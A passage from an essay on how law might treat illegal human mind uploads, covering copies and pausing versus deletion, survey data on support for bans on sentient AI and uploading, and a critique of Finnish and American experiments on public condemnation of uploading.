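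The case is harder if the police find a thousand copies of Daniel. Each has the same claim, but letting them all run would give the company's customers most of what the ban was meant to prevent. Backups that had never run would be easier to deal with, because destroying them would not end a separate life. If an upload were running much faster than a human, the police could not wait for a hearing before acting. A law could let them pause any illegal upload immediately, as they can detain a dangerous suspect, but require a court's permission to delete one.

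### What the public thinks

A ban on conscious machines would probably be popular in the United States. The non-profit Sentience Institute runs a nationally representative survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In 2021, 58 percent of respondents agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience ..." Forecasters had expected about 25 percent.

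Support was higher in 2023. The table combines results from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* with a figure for smarter-than-human AI that the Sentience Institute reported separately.

| Subject | Response in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Global ban on developing sentience in AI | 70% support |
| Ban on AI smarter than humans | 63% support |
| Global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans | 71% support |
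| Global ban on developing robot-human hybrids | 72% support |
| Uploading human minds to computers | 59% oppose |

Only the last result is about uploading, and people can oppose something without wanting a law against it. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, so actual support for bans may be somewhat lower. In the same survey, 71 percent thought sentient AI would deserve respect, while 38 percent supported legal rights for it. Many people would apparently forbid creating such minds but still want them treated decently, which is close to what a court might decide about Daniel.

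Experiments in Finland and the United States give some idea of why people object. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people: 268 Americans recruited online, 381 visitors to a Finnish library and 303 Finnish students. Participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his brain. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy them to a computer, until his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" from 1 to 7.

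People judged the scientist about as harshly whether he moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and whether or not his heart stopped. Their own attitudes mattered more. Those who cared about moral purity condemned him more, as did those who were easily disgusted by sexual matters. People who knew and liked science fiction were more approving. Religious people were more critical in the American study, but in Finland that link disappeared once the researchers took other moral attitudes into account.

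Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading. That finding is doubtful because they describe higher scores on their suicide scale as indicating approval of suicide, which would reverse the result.

The studies do not show how many people want a ban, because the researchers averaged the answers into a single score. Participants felt only mild disgust, on average rating the scientist's actions below 3 out of 7 for how disgusting or "dirty" they seemed. The participants were volunteers, who are probably more curious than most people. They judged a man who uploaded only himself, once, and threatened nobody, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would judge uploads that multiply or become superintelligent.

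If familiarity with uploading makes people more accepting of it, as the link with science fiction suggests, support for a ban could fall quickly as the technology gets closer, and fall further once some voters have an uploaded parent. A ban would therefore probably be easier to pass before the first upload exists.
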